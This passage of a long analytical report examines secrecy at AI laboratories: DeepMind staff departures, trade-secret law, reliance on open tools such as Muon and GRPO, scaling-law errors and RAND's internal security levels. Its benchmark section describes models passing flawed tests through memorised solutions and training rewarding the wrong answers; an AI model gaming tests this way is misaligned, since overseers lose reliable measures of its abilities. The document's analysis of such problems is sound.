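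Where people went seems at first to count against the link. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic keeps its compute multipliers secret even from most of its own staff, and OpenAI seldom discloses how much compute its models use. A researcher in training methods might well have been freer to publish at DeepMind than at either, even with a six-month wait. Meta has been more open, since anyone can download its Llama models, though critics dispute whether they are "open source".

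But people who leave over a publication ban may not go somewhere more open. A researcher might turn down $1 million from a secretive rival because DeepMind pays $750,000 and lets her publish. If DeepMind stops letting her publish, the rival's offer becomes the better one. A secretive company may also allow papers on her subject. Anthropic publishes its interpretability research and hired Carlini to continue his work on attacks.

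A better test is whether the people who left worked in the fields the embargo covered. It covered generative AI, and 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind specialised in language models or systems that also handle images and sound, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Specialists in robotics and machine learning for science made up a larger share of those who joined than of those who left. This pattern is consistent with the embargo driving people out, but competitors would also try hardest to hire language-model specialists. DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left. If that ratio held all year, it hired about 31 specialists in generative AI for every 19 it lost, which would not be the net loss Nolan describes.

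By Zeki's count, 13 of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold2 paper have also left DeepMind, even though protein research was not the main target of the embargo. DeepMind had moved most of the original team to other projects, including Gemini. A former research scientist says in a Sifted article that he left partly because he doubted his fundamental work would survive the push for products. Losing the work itself is a stronger reason to leave than having to wait six months to publish it.

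The staff Nolan interviewed for the August article on Zeki's figures blamed the departures on large offers from competitors, low morale, frustration that Google was behind, and the chance to own stock in Anthropic or OpenAI before they go public. They did not list publication rules, though one former engineer complained that people who had joined a research laboratory were suddenly building products. Earlier that month, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described people working 60-hour weeks on delayed models. Google paid some of them large retention bonuses.

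Others left over Google's work for the military. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety, resigned in June 2026, citing the company's deal with the Pentagon as the trigger. Two more researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, resigned over military work in the following months, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

Lack of compute is a less likely reason for leaving, since Google has more of it than most. Some people probably left DeepMind because of its publication rules, since staff said so at the time, but money and the change in the work seem to have mattered more.

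### What a senior researcher brings

Several researchers who left in 2026 had shaped the field. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and helped lead Gemini, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic within days, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. In August, the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three other prominent researchers to found a company called Discovery Loop.

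Shazeer had left Google before, because it was slow to turn his chatbot into a product. Google brought him back in 2024 through a reported $2.7 billion deal with his company, Character.ai. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, links the news of Shazeer's and Jumper's departures to a fall of more than 5% in Google's share price. Neither man has publicly explained his decision. Kahn doubts that money was the main reason, and thinks Jumper would have moved only for a better scientific opportunity.

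According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, employers hope such people will bring judgment about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other good scientists. A paper or a stolen file gives a laboratory little of this. If only one idea in twenty works, somebody who can pick out the better half before testing saves half the compute. Much of that judgment comes from having seen experiments fail, and laboratories rarely publish their failures.

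Axios also lists what top researchers consider when they choose an employer: money, computing power, the company's chance of leading the field, and whether they trust its leaders. That list doesn't include freedom to publish either. Someone with Shazeer's reputation hardly needs another paper to prove his ability, so publication rules may matter much more to lesser-known researchers.

### What the law lets a leaver take along

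California, where many of the laboratories are, does not let employers use contract clauses to stop staff from leaving for a competitor. Since January 2024 the state has also let employees sue over these clauses, even if they signed them elsewhere, and has required employers to tell staff that the clauses are void. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, a lawyers' analysis of recent cases, describes trade-secret law as one of the few tools employers have left.

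Trade secret law is a weak tool for protecting what people remember. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025. In the final version of its case, xAI accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of revealing its training techniques for the model Grok 4 in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for good on 15 June 2026, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports. She found nothing to show that OpenAI had encouraged Li to reveal secrets or knew that he might have done so. Even if Li had revealed secrets, merely hearing them would not have made OpenAI liable.

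Lin also considered it routine to ask candidates about their previous work, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*. OpenAI says it never obtained xAI's secrets and that Li never worked at OpenAI. xAI has appealed, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, and is fighting OpenAI's demand for more than $1 million in legal fees (Clough 2026, *XAI Fights OpenAI's $1 Million Trade Secrets Fee Bid*).

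Taking files is more dangerous. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing a former engineer of downloading dozens of confidential files after he had left for OpenAI. It also claims that OpenAI's hardware chief told candidates to bring Apple parts to interviews (Eadicicco and Gold, 2026, *Apple accuses OpenAI of using stolen trade secrets*). In October, OpenAI in turn accused one of its own former employees of taking confidential files about an unreleased AI product to Apple (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). No court has ruled on either company's claims, and Apple's suit is about devices, not training methods.

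According to the lawyers' analysis, Apple itself won a case on the opposite principle in 2020. A California appeals court held that former employees may use their own knowledge in a new job, because a ban would amount to a non-compete clause imposed after the fact. An AI laboratory can therefore sue someone who copies its training code, but it has little protection when a former employee uses what they remember about which methods worked.

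DeepMind can be stricter in Britain. It has made some staff wait months before joining a competitor, and some senior researchers have had to spend a full year on paid leave, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). At Amodei's rate, the methods a researcher knew at the start of that year would need four times as much compute as the newest methods by the end. Their judgment probably goes out of date more slowly. DeepMind also has to pay researchers who are doing no work for it, and the restriction may lead some recruits to choose a job in California instead.

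Some of DeepMind's British contracts banned staff from ever criticising the company. Employees protested in the autumn of 2026, and Google said new hires would no longer have to keep silent after leaving. Google may have wanted to avoid bad publicity as much as to make recruiting easier.

### If one laboratory closes, and if all do

Suppose five laboratories compete for the same researchers and all let them publish. If one stops, researchers can do similar work elsewhere and still write papers, so on Stern's figures that laboratory would have to pay a third more. If the other four also stop, none has to pay extra. The researchers are worse off, but each laboratory can recruit about as easily as before, except from people who would rather stay at a university.

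Universities seem unlikely to keep many of the researchers who want to publish. Sanders and Schneier cite a model of who moves from universities to industry, based on nearly seven million papers. Highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move in the following year as those ten years in with average citations. By Bostrom's argument, these highly cited early-career researchers have the most to gain from publishing. Some of them will have moved while companies still published freely, so the figure may overstate how willing they are to work in secret.

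DeepMind began restricting publication later than OpenAI and Anthropic, which by April 2025 already kept most of their training methods secret. It therefore gave up an advantage over them but did not become the only secretive laboratory competing with open ones. That may be why it could still hire about two people for each one it lost. LeCun's warning that good scientists avoid secretive employers applies best to a company whose competitors still publish.

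Losing a researcher probably hurts a laboratory more if no laboratory publishes. The competitor that hires the researcher then gets a skilled person who may also know methods and failed experiments it could not learn about in any other way. If all laboratories published, it could have read about most of those methods already. As long as AI systems can't replace these researchers, secrecy gives laboratories a reason to bid more for them, and each has to spend more to keep its own. The Manhattan Project avoided this bidding because its scientists had no competitor to go to.

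Secrecy also raises the risk of leaks in job interviews. A candidate with no recent papers to discuss has to prove their ability some other way, most obviously by describing unpublished work. If xAI's account of Li's presentation is true, its secrets got out this way.

A laboratory that publishes only selected work, as Anthropic does with interpretability, wouldn't satisfy a researcher who wants credit for a better optimizer. It could still attract safety or security researchers, especially if other employers make them wait for permission to publish.

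## Dependence on outside tools, published ideas and criticism

A laboratory that hides its own methods can still read published research, test other people's ideas and download free software, because nobody makes readers publish in return. Academics want credit, chip makers want to sell chips, and smaller developers want attention and recruits, so they all have reasons to keep sharing, even with a company that gives nothing back.

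A secretive laboratory can still use outside tools and published research, but it benefits from them less than it might seem. Outsiders write software for the designs they know about, and they improve and check only the methods they can see. The laboratory can't ask an outside expert for help without explaining what it is doing. And if enough laboratories stop publishing, it will have less outside research to use.

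### The open software in a training run

To train a new language model, a laboratory's researchers usually start by describing the network in a framework such as PyTorch, which Meta started, or JAX, from Google. They write only the calculation that turns text into predictions, and the framework works out the gradient for every weight, which would be very tedious to program by hand. OpenAI announced in 2020 that it was standardising on PyTorch, and Google trains Gemini with JAX.

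The framework passes the arithmetic to kernels, small programs that run on the chips. The best known is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues, then mostly at Stanford, published in 2022. Attention compares each token with the others, so a text of n tokens produces up to n² scores. A text of 100,000 tokens produces up to ten billion, which take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a model repeats the comparison many times in every layer. Moving the scores in and out of the chip's main memory takes longer than computing them. FlashAttention works through them in blocks that fit into a small, fast memory and keeps running totals, so it never stores all the scores at once. Gundlach and colleagues point out that it saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Estimates of compute-equivalent gains therefore don't include these savings.

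A large training run needs thousands of chips, and open-source software such as Microsoft's DeepSpeed and NVIDIA's Megatron divides the model among them and combines their results. Once the model is ready, a serving program such as vLLM, from the University of California, Berkeley, handles users' requests. A model keeps intermediate results for everything a user has written so far, and older programs reserved one long stretch of memory for each conversation. vLLM's developers found that only 20–38% of that memory held anything useful, so they stored the results in small blocks instead.

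Closed laboratories don't publish a list of the software they use, and they have certainly rewritten parts of it. But Hall and colleagues note that most software contains some open-source code, and that companies pay for much of the work on the busiest open projects even though competitors can use the result. When a company shares a tool, outsiders test it, and the company can hire people who already know it. Sharing the tool also reveals little about any particular model. OpenAI published Triton, a language for writing kernels, in 2021, but in 2023 it declined to disclose GPT-4's architecture.

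### Private copies and isolated networks

A secret method often needs changes to this software. The laboratory can make a fork, its own copy with private changes, but its engineers then have to merge in the public changes every few weeks and test the result. If they put this off, they go without bug fixes and support for new chips. If the secret method changes attention, FlashAttention may not support it, and the laboratory then has to write its own kernel and retune it for each generation of hardware.

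Outsiders do much of this work for a public method. PyTorch now includes the Muon optimizer, and according to its blog, DeepSpeed supports Muon too. NVIDIA has adapted its large-scale training software to Muon and compared its speed with AdamW's on one of its recent systems. Muon's updates take more computation than AdamW's, and the difference grows quickly with model size, so *Gram Newton-Schulz* offers a faster way to do the step that takes the most computation. A company that had kept Muon secret would have had to do all of this work itself, much as GCHQ would have had to develop its public-key methods alone.

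Private code also has fewer people to find its bugs. Suppose a bug spoils one training run in 1,000. A laboratory that does 200 runs a month will wait five months, on average, to see it once. If people elsewhere do 100,000 runs a month with the same software, the bug will spoil about 100 of them every month, and somebody will probably report it. A laboratory that uses the public version can then get the fix without ever encountering the bug.

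Silent mistakes are harder to find. In October 2024, Daniel Han of the start-up Unsloth publicised one in Hugging Face's Transformers, a very widely used library. When a batch of text is too big for the memory, the software splits it up and adds the gradients together. The library averaged the error within each part and then averaged the parts, although some were longer than others. If one part has 10 tokens with an average error of 3, and another has 90 tokens with an average error of 1, the correct average is

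(10 × 3 + 90 × 1)/100 = 1.2,

but the library would have calculated (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Training still worked, only slightly worse, so most people noticed nothing. The maintainers corrected it within days.

However, one researcher had noticed the problem in 2021, and it went unfixed through three years of public use. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix it promptly. Those who benefit from open software also have too little reason to help maintain it. A laboratory that uses open software without reporting anything back makes this worse, though it can usually submit a bug fix without revealing much.

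Strict security also makes it harder for a laboratory to use outside tools. RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights recommends strong limits on outside software at the highest level of security. These limits make sense because outside software can carry malicious code. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as one that PyTorch's test version needed. For five days, people who installed the test version on Linux could also get a program that collected private files and sent them off the machine.

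A network with no outside connection would have stopped the files from leaving. But engineers on such a network can't get a new package quickly, because somebody has to inspect every version and carry it in. They can't easily send out a crash report either, because it might contain the code they are protecting. If the laboratory writes its own replacements for public packages, it avoids malicious ones but gets software that hardly anyone has tested. It could instead wait a few weeks before installing each public update, by which time other people will often have found the worst faults. This takes less work but leaves known bugs in place for longer. Laboratories don't publish how many engineers do this work, so the total effort is hard to estimate.

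### Muon, from a speed contest to DeepSeek

The Muon optimizer shows how much a public idea can improve after its release. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had published nanoGPT, a short program for training a small language model, and people began competing to speed up the training. Keller Jordan and several others introduced Muon in that competition in October 2024. Jordan claimed in *Muon optimizer* that the model learned more than 30% more from the same amount of text, for less than 3% extra time.

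Muon starts from M, a running average of the gradients for one block of weights. Any such matrix can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ,

where U and V contain directions and Σ says how strong each direction is. A few directions usually dominate. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength, so that the model also learns from the weak ones. Calculating U and V exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales M so that no strength is above 1, calls the result X, and repeats this step five times:

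X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

The step turns each strength s into a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵. With Jordan's values for a, b and c (3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315), a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two. Further steps keep it roughly between 0.7 and 1.2, which is close enough to 1 in practice.

The contest also dealt with the badly tuned comparisons that Wen and colleagues found in many optimizer papers. A new method had to beat the existing record, and anyone who could make AdamW faster than Muon could take the record by switching back to AdamW. That made Muon more credible than its predecessors. In the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), the mathematician Michael Crawshaw says ten years of attempts to replace Adam, AdamW's forerunner, have left a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses".

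Jordan did not know whether Muon would work on models with tens of billions of parameters. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, took up the question early in 2025. It added the shrinkage term from AdamW and corrected the size of the updates. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical entry of UVᵀ is 1/√max(A, B), which makes updates to large matrices very small. Moonshot multiplied them by

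0.2·√max(A, B)

so that the typical entry is always 0.2, about the same as with AdamW. A laboratory could then switch to Muon and keep the learning rate it had already tuned. Moonshot trained a model with 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens this way, published the code, and later used Muon for its much larger Kimi K2.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits both Jordan and Moonshot. DeepSeek uses Muon for most of its model and AdamW for the input and output layers and a few small components. It left out Moonshot's fix for attention scores that grow out of control, because its own attention design already prevents this. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) lists GLM-5 and Qwen3.8-Flash as other models trained with Muon.

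Meanwhile Robert Gower, a mathematician at the Flatiron Institute in New York, saw that nobody had worked out the best values for a, b and c. He recruited David Persson, a specialist in linear algebra, and Noah Amsel, a doctoral student. They proved which values are best and found that the values should change at every repetition. Their method, Polar Express, is now part of the record-setting versions of Muon. Amsel told the Simons Foundation that Microsoft Research uses it and that it is in larger, "frontier-scale" models. Persson hadn't realised that he could contribute to machine learning until Gower brought him the problem. A secretive laboratory would have trouble finding someone like him, since it can't describe the problem to people it hasn't hired.

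Any closed laboratory can now use the improved Muon for free. OpenAI has also hired Jordan, though it has not said whether it trains its models with his optimizer. But each laboratory still has to find out whether the method suits its own models. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* says it remains unclear when Muon beats AdamW. In its experiments, Muon made fast progress at first and then slowed down, so a short test would make it look better than a long one.

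### DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning method

OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without saying how it had trained the model. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a similar model, R1, and a paper on its method. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and receives a reward if it succeeds. It had described its version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in a 2024 paper on mathematics.

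The model answers the same question several times, and a program checks each answer and gives it a reward r, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets a score

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and training makes answers with positive scores more likely. If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6. The usual method before this trained a second network, often as big as the first, to predict how well the model would do. GRPO saves that expense by comparing the answers with one another.

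Other developers adopted GRPO within months. Alibaba used it to train its Qwen3 models, and the French company Mistral used a modified version for its first reasoning model in June 2025. By then outsiders had also found faults in it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) pointed out that the original formula divides each answer's effect by its length. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 100 tokens, which teaches the model to write longer answers when it is wrong. DeepSeek had presented the growing length of its model's answers as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer, but some of that growth may have come from this fault.

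DeepSeek's paper also left out a lot. When researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried the method on a model with 32 billion parameters, the model scored 30% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for a model of the same size. They reached 50% only after making several changes, which they published with their code as *DAPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025). Mistral's version included some of the same changes. A company that had only DeepSeek's paper still had to run experiments on its own compute to make the method work, or wait for someone else to run them.

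OpenAI could also read all of this. If its secret method divided by length, as GRPO did, the company could have learned of the fault from Liu and colleagues. But nobody outside the company could have found some other fault in the method. A laboratory can learn less from other people's corrections the more its methods differ from the public ones.

### How much companies still publish

Companies produce nearly all of the leading AI models, although most AI papers come from universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 68.1% of AI papers in 2024 to academia and 11.5% to industry. Of the 95 notable AI models it counts for 2025, companies alone made 87 and universities alone made one.

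Companies accounted for 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2022 but only six of the top 100 from 2024. These figures seem to leave out papers that companies wrote jointly with universities, since Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers. The ranking may also change as the newer papers are cited more.

Conference records show a smaller and earlier decline. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used acknowledgements to identify who funded almost 50,000 papers from ten leading conferences. Industry funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers authorship at five conferences up to 2024. The share of papers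 with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen. Company papers have become better documented than academic ones, so companies may be publishing fewer papers but choosing those they can describe fully.

These shares could fall even if companies published as much as ever, because universities might be publishing more. Some companies also put their work on their own websites instead of sending it to conferences. Training code is closer to what a rival would want to know. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open training code as without it. In 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, developers withheld the code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for four.

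These figures can't show whether Aschenbrenner was right to dismiss academia. A paper on medical images may get more citations than one whose method makes language models cheaper to train, and researchers can't cite work that is kept secret. Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers increasingly cite other industry-funded papers. If companies learn mainly from each other, they lose more when other companies stop publishing than when universities do.

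Chinese developers have made up for part of this loss. Every model that *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* lists as trained with Muon comes from a Chinese company that published a report about it. The American laboratories that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect from China can therefore read a good deal of Chinese research. This access may not last, because a company that publishes to attract attention while it is behind may stop once it has something to lose.

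### Whether experiments can replace critics

Flaws in secret systems tend to remain, as they did in Clipper. Hall and colleagues add that publishing a flaw teaches other designers what to avoid. A secretive AI laboratory may therefore leave its own mistakes uncorrected and repeat mistakes that others have kept secret.

AI researchers can reply that they get faster feedback than cryptographers. A cipher with a hidden weakness works until somebody attacks it, whereas a bad optimizer makes the training error fall more slowly, which the researcher can see within hours without anyone reviewing the idea. A laboratory that tests thousands of ideas a year will throw out most of the bad ones by itself.

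However, experiments only test what researchers think to try. Researchers long believed that SGD, a simpler optimizer than Adam, was much worse at training transformers. They had compared the two many times, and the comparisons were quick and gave clear results. But a later study that Gundlach and colleagues cite found only a very small gap when SGD had the right settings.

### The 2020 scaling laws

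The most expensive mistake of this kind probably concerned the size of language models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published rules for predicting how a model improves as it grows. One of them said how to divide a larger compute budget, C, between more parameters, N, and more training tokens, D. Kaplan's team recommended spending most of it on parameters:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27.

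In 2022, after training more than 400 models, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute. The difference between this rule and Kaplan's grows with compute. With 1,000 times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model 155 times as big, trained on 6.5 times as much text, while Hoffmann's rule multiplies both by about 32. A developer who scaled up a small model by Kaplan's rule would end up with one five times too large, trained on a fifth of the text it needed.

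Hoffmann's team tested this directly. DeepMind had recently trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The team used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on almost every test and needed less compute to run because it was smaller.

Gundlach and colleagues summarise what later research found wrong with the 2020 work. Kaplan's team had used small models and left out the embedding parameters, which form the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table is a large part of a small model. In one with six layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it holds about 26 million parameters, and the rest of the network holds only 19 million. In GPT-3 it holds less than half a percent of the parameters. Leaving it out made the smallest models seem smaller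 than they were, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does.

The team also raised the learning rate gradually over the same number of steps in every run. A warm-up of 3,000 steps is 30% of a run of 10,000 steps but only 1% of a run of 300,000. Small models therefore seemed to need more text than they really did, which made the amount of text needed seem to grow more slowly with model size than it really does.

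These mistakes caused no failures. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens, was the best language model of its time, and bigger models kept getting better, as the rule predicted. To see the problem, somebody had to train a smaller model on more text with the same compute, which was a waste according to the rule. Small tests would have done little to reveal the problem because, in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, the two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested and diverge only at larger ones.

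Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at the amounts of compute common in 2023. A laboratory that spent $100 million following the old rule could have had the same result for $27 million with the corrected one. They note that nobody knows how many developers followed either rule, so the actual savings may have been smaller.

If Buck Shlegeris is right that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the correct rule first (he gives no source), closed laboratories can find a serious mistake without outside critics. His report is weaker evidence that they can find it independently of each other, because Kaplan and several of his co-authors had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and the two companies may have shared one discovery. The correction also took time. Near the end of 2021, DeepMind was still presenting Gopher, and Microsoft and NVIDIA had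 just trained a model with 530 billion parameters on even less text. If someone at OpenAI had published the correction as soon as they knew it, all three companies could have saved much of their compute.

Outsiders continued to find mistakes after 2022. Hoffmann's team had blamed Kaplan's result mainly on how Kaplan's team lowered the learning rate during a run. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced both teams' rules with small models and found that changing this was not essential to getting Hoffmann's. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, checked DeepMind's work without large computers. They reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that one of DeepMind's three calculations did not fit its own measurements. Its margins of error were so narrow that they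 would have required more than 600,000 training runs. The main conclusion held, but many people had used the faulty formula for their own predictions.

### When the test itself is wrong

Fast experiments also require a reliable way to measure results. Many developers tested programming ability with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model gets a description of a fault and changes the code, and then a program runs tests to check whether the change works. OpenAI paid professional programmers to screen the problems in 2024. Scores rose from 60% to nearly 100%, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026).

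In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems in a coding benchmark that models most often failed. The Decoder described the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of those problems, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might require a function name that the problem description never mentions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the original solution can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail, so a score close to 100% may partly measure memory.

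An invented example shows how this can mislead a laboratory. Its current model solves 276 of the 418 sound problems and passes 20 of the 82 unfair ones, for a total of 296. With one new training method, the model solves 293 sound problems and still passes 20 unfair ones, for a total of 313. Another method teaches the model no new skill but helps it remember old solutions, so it still solves 276 sound problems but passes 50 unfair ones, for a total of 326. The laboratory measures both methods accurately within a day, but wrongly chooses the second because its total is higher.

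Few people can check the answers to FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, because Epoch keeps most of the problems private so that developers can't train their models on them. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest group now contains 43 problems, so a single wrong answer key changes a model's score on that group by more than two percentage points. Publishing the problems would have helped mathematicians find the errors sooner, but it would also have let the answers get into training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

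A laboratory can avoid some of this by measuring how well a model predicts new text, which needs no answer key. That works for the main training run but not for reinforcement learning, where tests determine which answers the model learns to repeat. With GRPO, a correct solution that fails an unfair test gets a negative score if other answers to the same problem pass, and training then makes the correct solution less likely.

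Laboratories write or buy many of these training tasks and keep them secret, so outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. OpenAI's experience with screened public problems suggests that some of the secret tasks will contain mistakes too. Its engineers can examine the tasks their models fail, as they did for the audit, but they have less reason to examine the tasks their models pass, even though a model may pass some of them for the wrong reason.

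## Secrecy between teams inside a large laboratory

When a laboratory keeps its training tasks secret from outsiders, employees on other teams can still check them, provided the laboratory gives them access. A company with thousands of employees has specialists in almost every part of the work, so a researcher who doubts a result can ask a colleague who has run a hundred similar tests. A large staff can therefore replace much of the outside help that the laboratory loses through secrecy, as it did at Los Alamos.

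A large staff also makes a secret harder to keep. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person who knows a method has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any given year. The chance that at least one of n people does so is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

or about 1% for ten people, 10% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand. The usual remedy is to divide the staff. If the laboratory has ten secrets and tells each one to a different hundred of its thousand employees, any particular secret has about a 10% chance of getting out. The chance that somebody leaks something is still 63%, but that person can give away only a tenth of what the laboratory knows. In return, each method now has a hundred people who can improve it or find its faults instead of a thousand.

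### A researcher's day at five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how work would change at each of RAND's five insight security levels (ISLs). Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, and level 5 is meant to stop the most important operations of the most capable states. Each level adds rules to the one below. The researchers illustrate the changes with a fictional Dr. Chen, who asks about another team's training recipe at each level.

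At level 1 the company has ordinary security, such as encrypted messages and protected logins, but no internal barriers, so Dr. Chen opens the other team's files and reads the recipe. At level 2 she can't open them, because teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. She asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team, who decides that a summary is enough. There is no formal procedure, so the wait depends on how quickly the two managers reply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these two levels to cause little trouble and think many laboratories may already have reached them.

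Formal compartments begin at level 3. Each has a code name, a list of people with access and its own non-disclosure agreement. The compartment's owner must now approve Dr. Chen's request, and someone inside writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. Software logs the transfer and raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything. She can't use her own laptop or a USB stick for research, and the company limits what she can copy from her screen. Someone must review any new outside software package before she can use it. Defence contractors already work under rules like these, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to start noticing the constraints at this level.

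At level 4, two people from the other compartment must approve the request. The summary carries a mark that identifies Dr. Chen as its recipient, and her computer restricts where she can send anything she writes based on it. The most sensitive work runs on networks that aren't connected to the internet. She leaves her phone outside, is checked on her way out, and can log in remotely only from a few approved offices. She needs permission to travel abroad and can't use AI coding assistants that run on another company's computers. The security team may also plant slightly altered training recipes to trace a leak by the version that turns up. A researcher who builds on a planted recipe could draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment unless the changes are harmless.

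At level 5, Dr. Chen no longer knows who works in the other compartment. She sends her question to an administrative office whose staff aren't allowed to see technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it across on a storage device. Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments, and anyone who moves between them may have to wait through a cooling-off period. Staff can't work on the protected methods from home, and some may have to live on or next to the site. The laboratory may also have to limit access to people with one country's security clearance, which would shut out many of its foreign researchers. The rules allow no exceptions, even if a system breaks down.

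The extra time matters most for follow-up questions. If Dr. Chen notices something odd in the recipe at level 1, she can ask about it a minute later. At level 5, she has to repeat the whole procedure for each question, so she may decide that it isn't worth asking, and nobody will record the loss. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the rule against working in two compartments is especially hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine insights from several areas.

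A laboratory doesn't have to protect all its information equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. A laboratory could also guard one especially valuable method strictly and leave the rest of its research open to all staff. But it can't move up to the highest levels quickly, because secure buildings and background checks can take years to arrange. A laboratory that expects to need them has to start paying for them early.

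### What RAND's experts disagreed about

Twenty experts helped develop the levels. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The team also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts. The participants judged which threats each kind of adversary could carry out and which protective measures would work against them. The team then compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

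The experts broadly agreed about levels 1 and 2, and they strongly agreed that protecting insights requires compartments. They disagreed about the measures that would most harm productivity and collaboration. Both sides generally accepted that protection was needed and that strong protection would have serious drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks in a particular organisation. Some people from traditional cybersecurity also doubted that soundproof rooms and similar precautions were worth the money, while most of those with a background in intelligence considered them essential against foreign states.

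RAND did not measure the productivity loss, so the experts could agree that strict security would slow a laboratory without knowing whether the slowdown would be 5% or 50%. As a group, they also knew more about security than about AI research. RAND lists four participants with expertise in security engineering and four in security leadership, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict

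OpenAI used strict compartments, which it called "information tenting", while developing o1, its first reasoning model. Only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, and OpenAI has since refined the rules. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

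The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes later measures, such as biometric access controls and internal systems that stay offline unless somebody approves a connection. OpenAI sped up this work after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). These accounts seem to rely on a single Financial Times report with unnamed sources, and none gives a figure for the delay.

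Elsewhere in the company, OpenAI's staff could see a great deal. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters, for The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, that most of its code was in one shared repository, where anyone with access could look up the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither the weights nor other critical details of its models. On RAND's scale, biometric locks and offline systems belong to level 4, while a repository open to everyone who writes code is closer to level 1.

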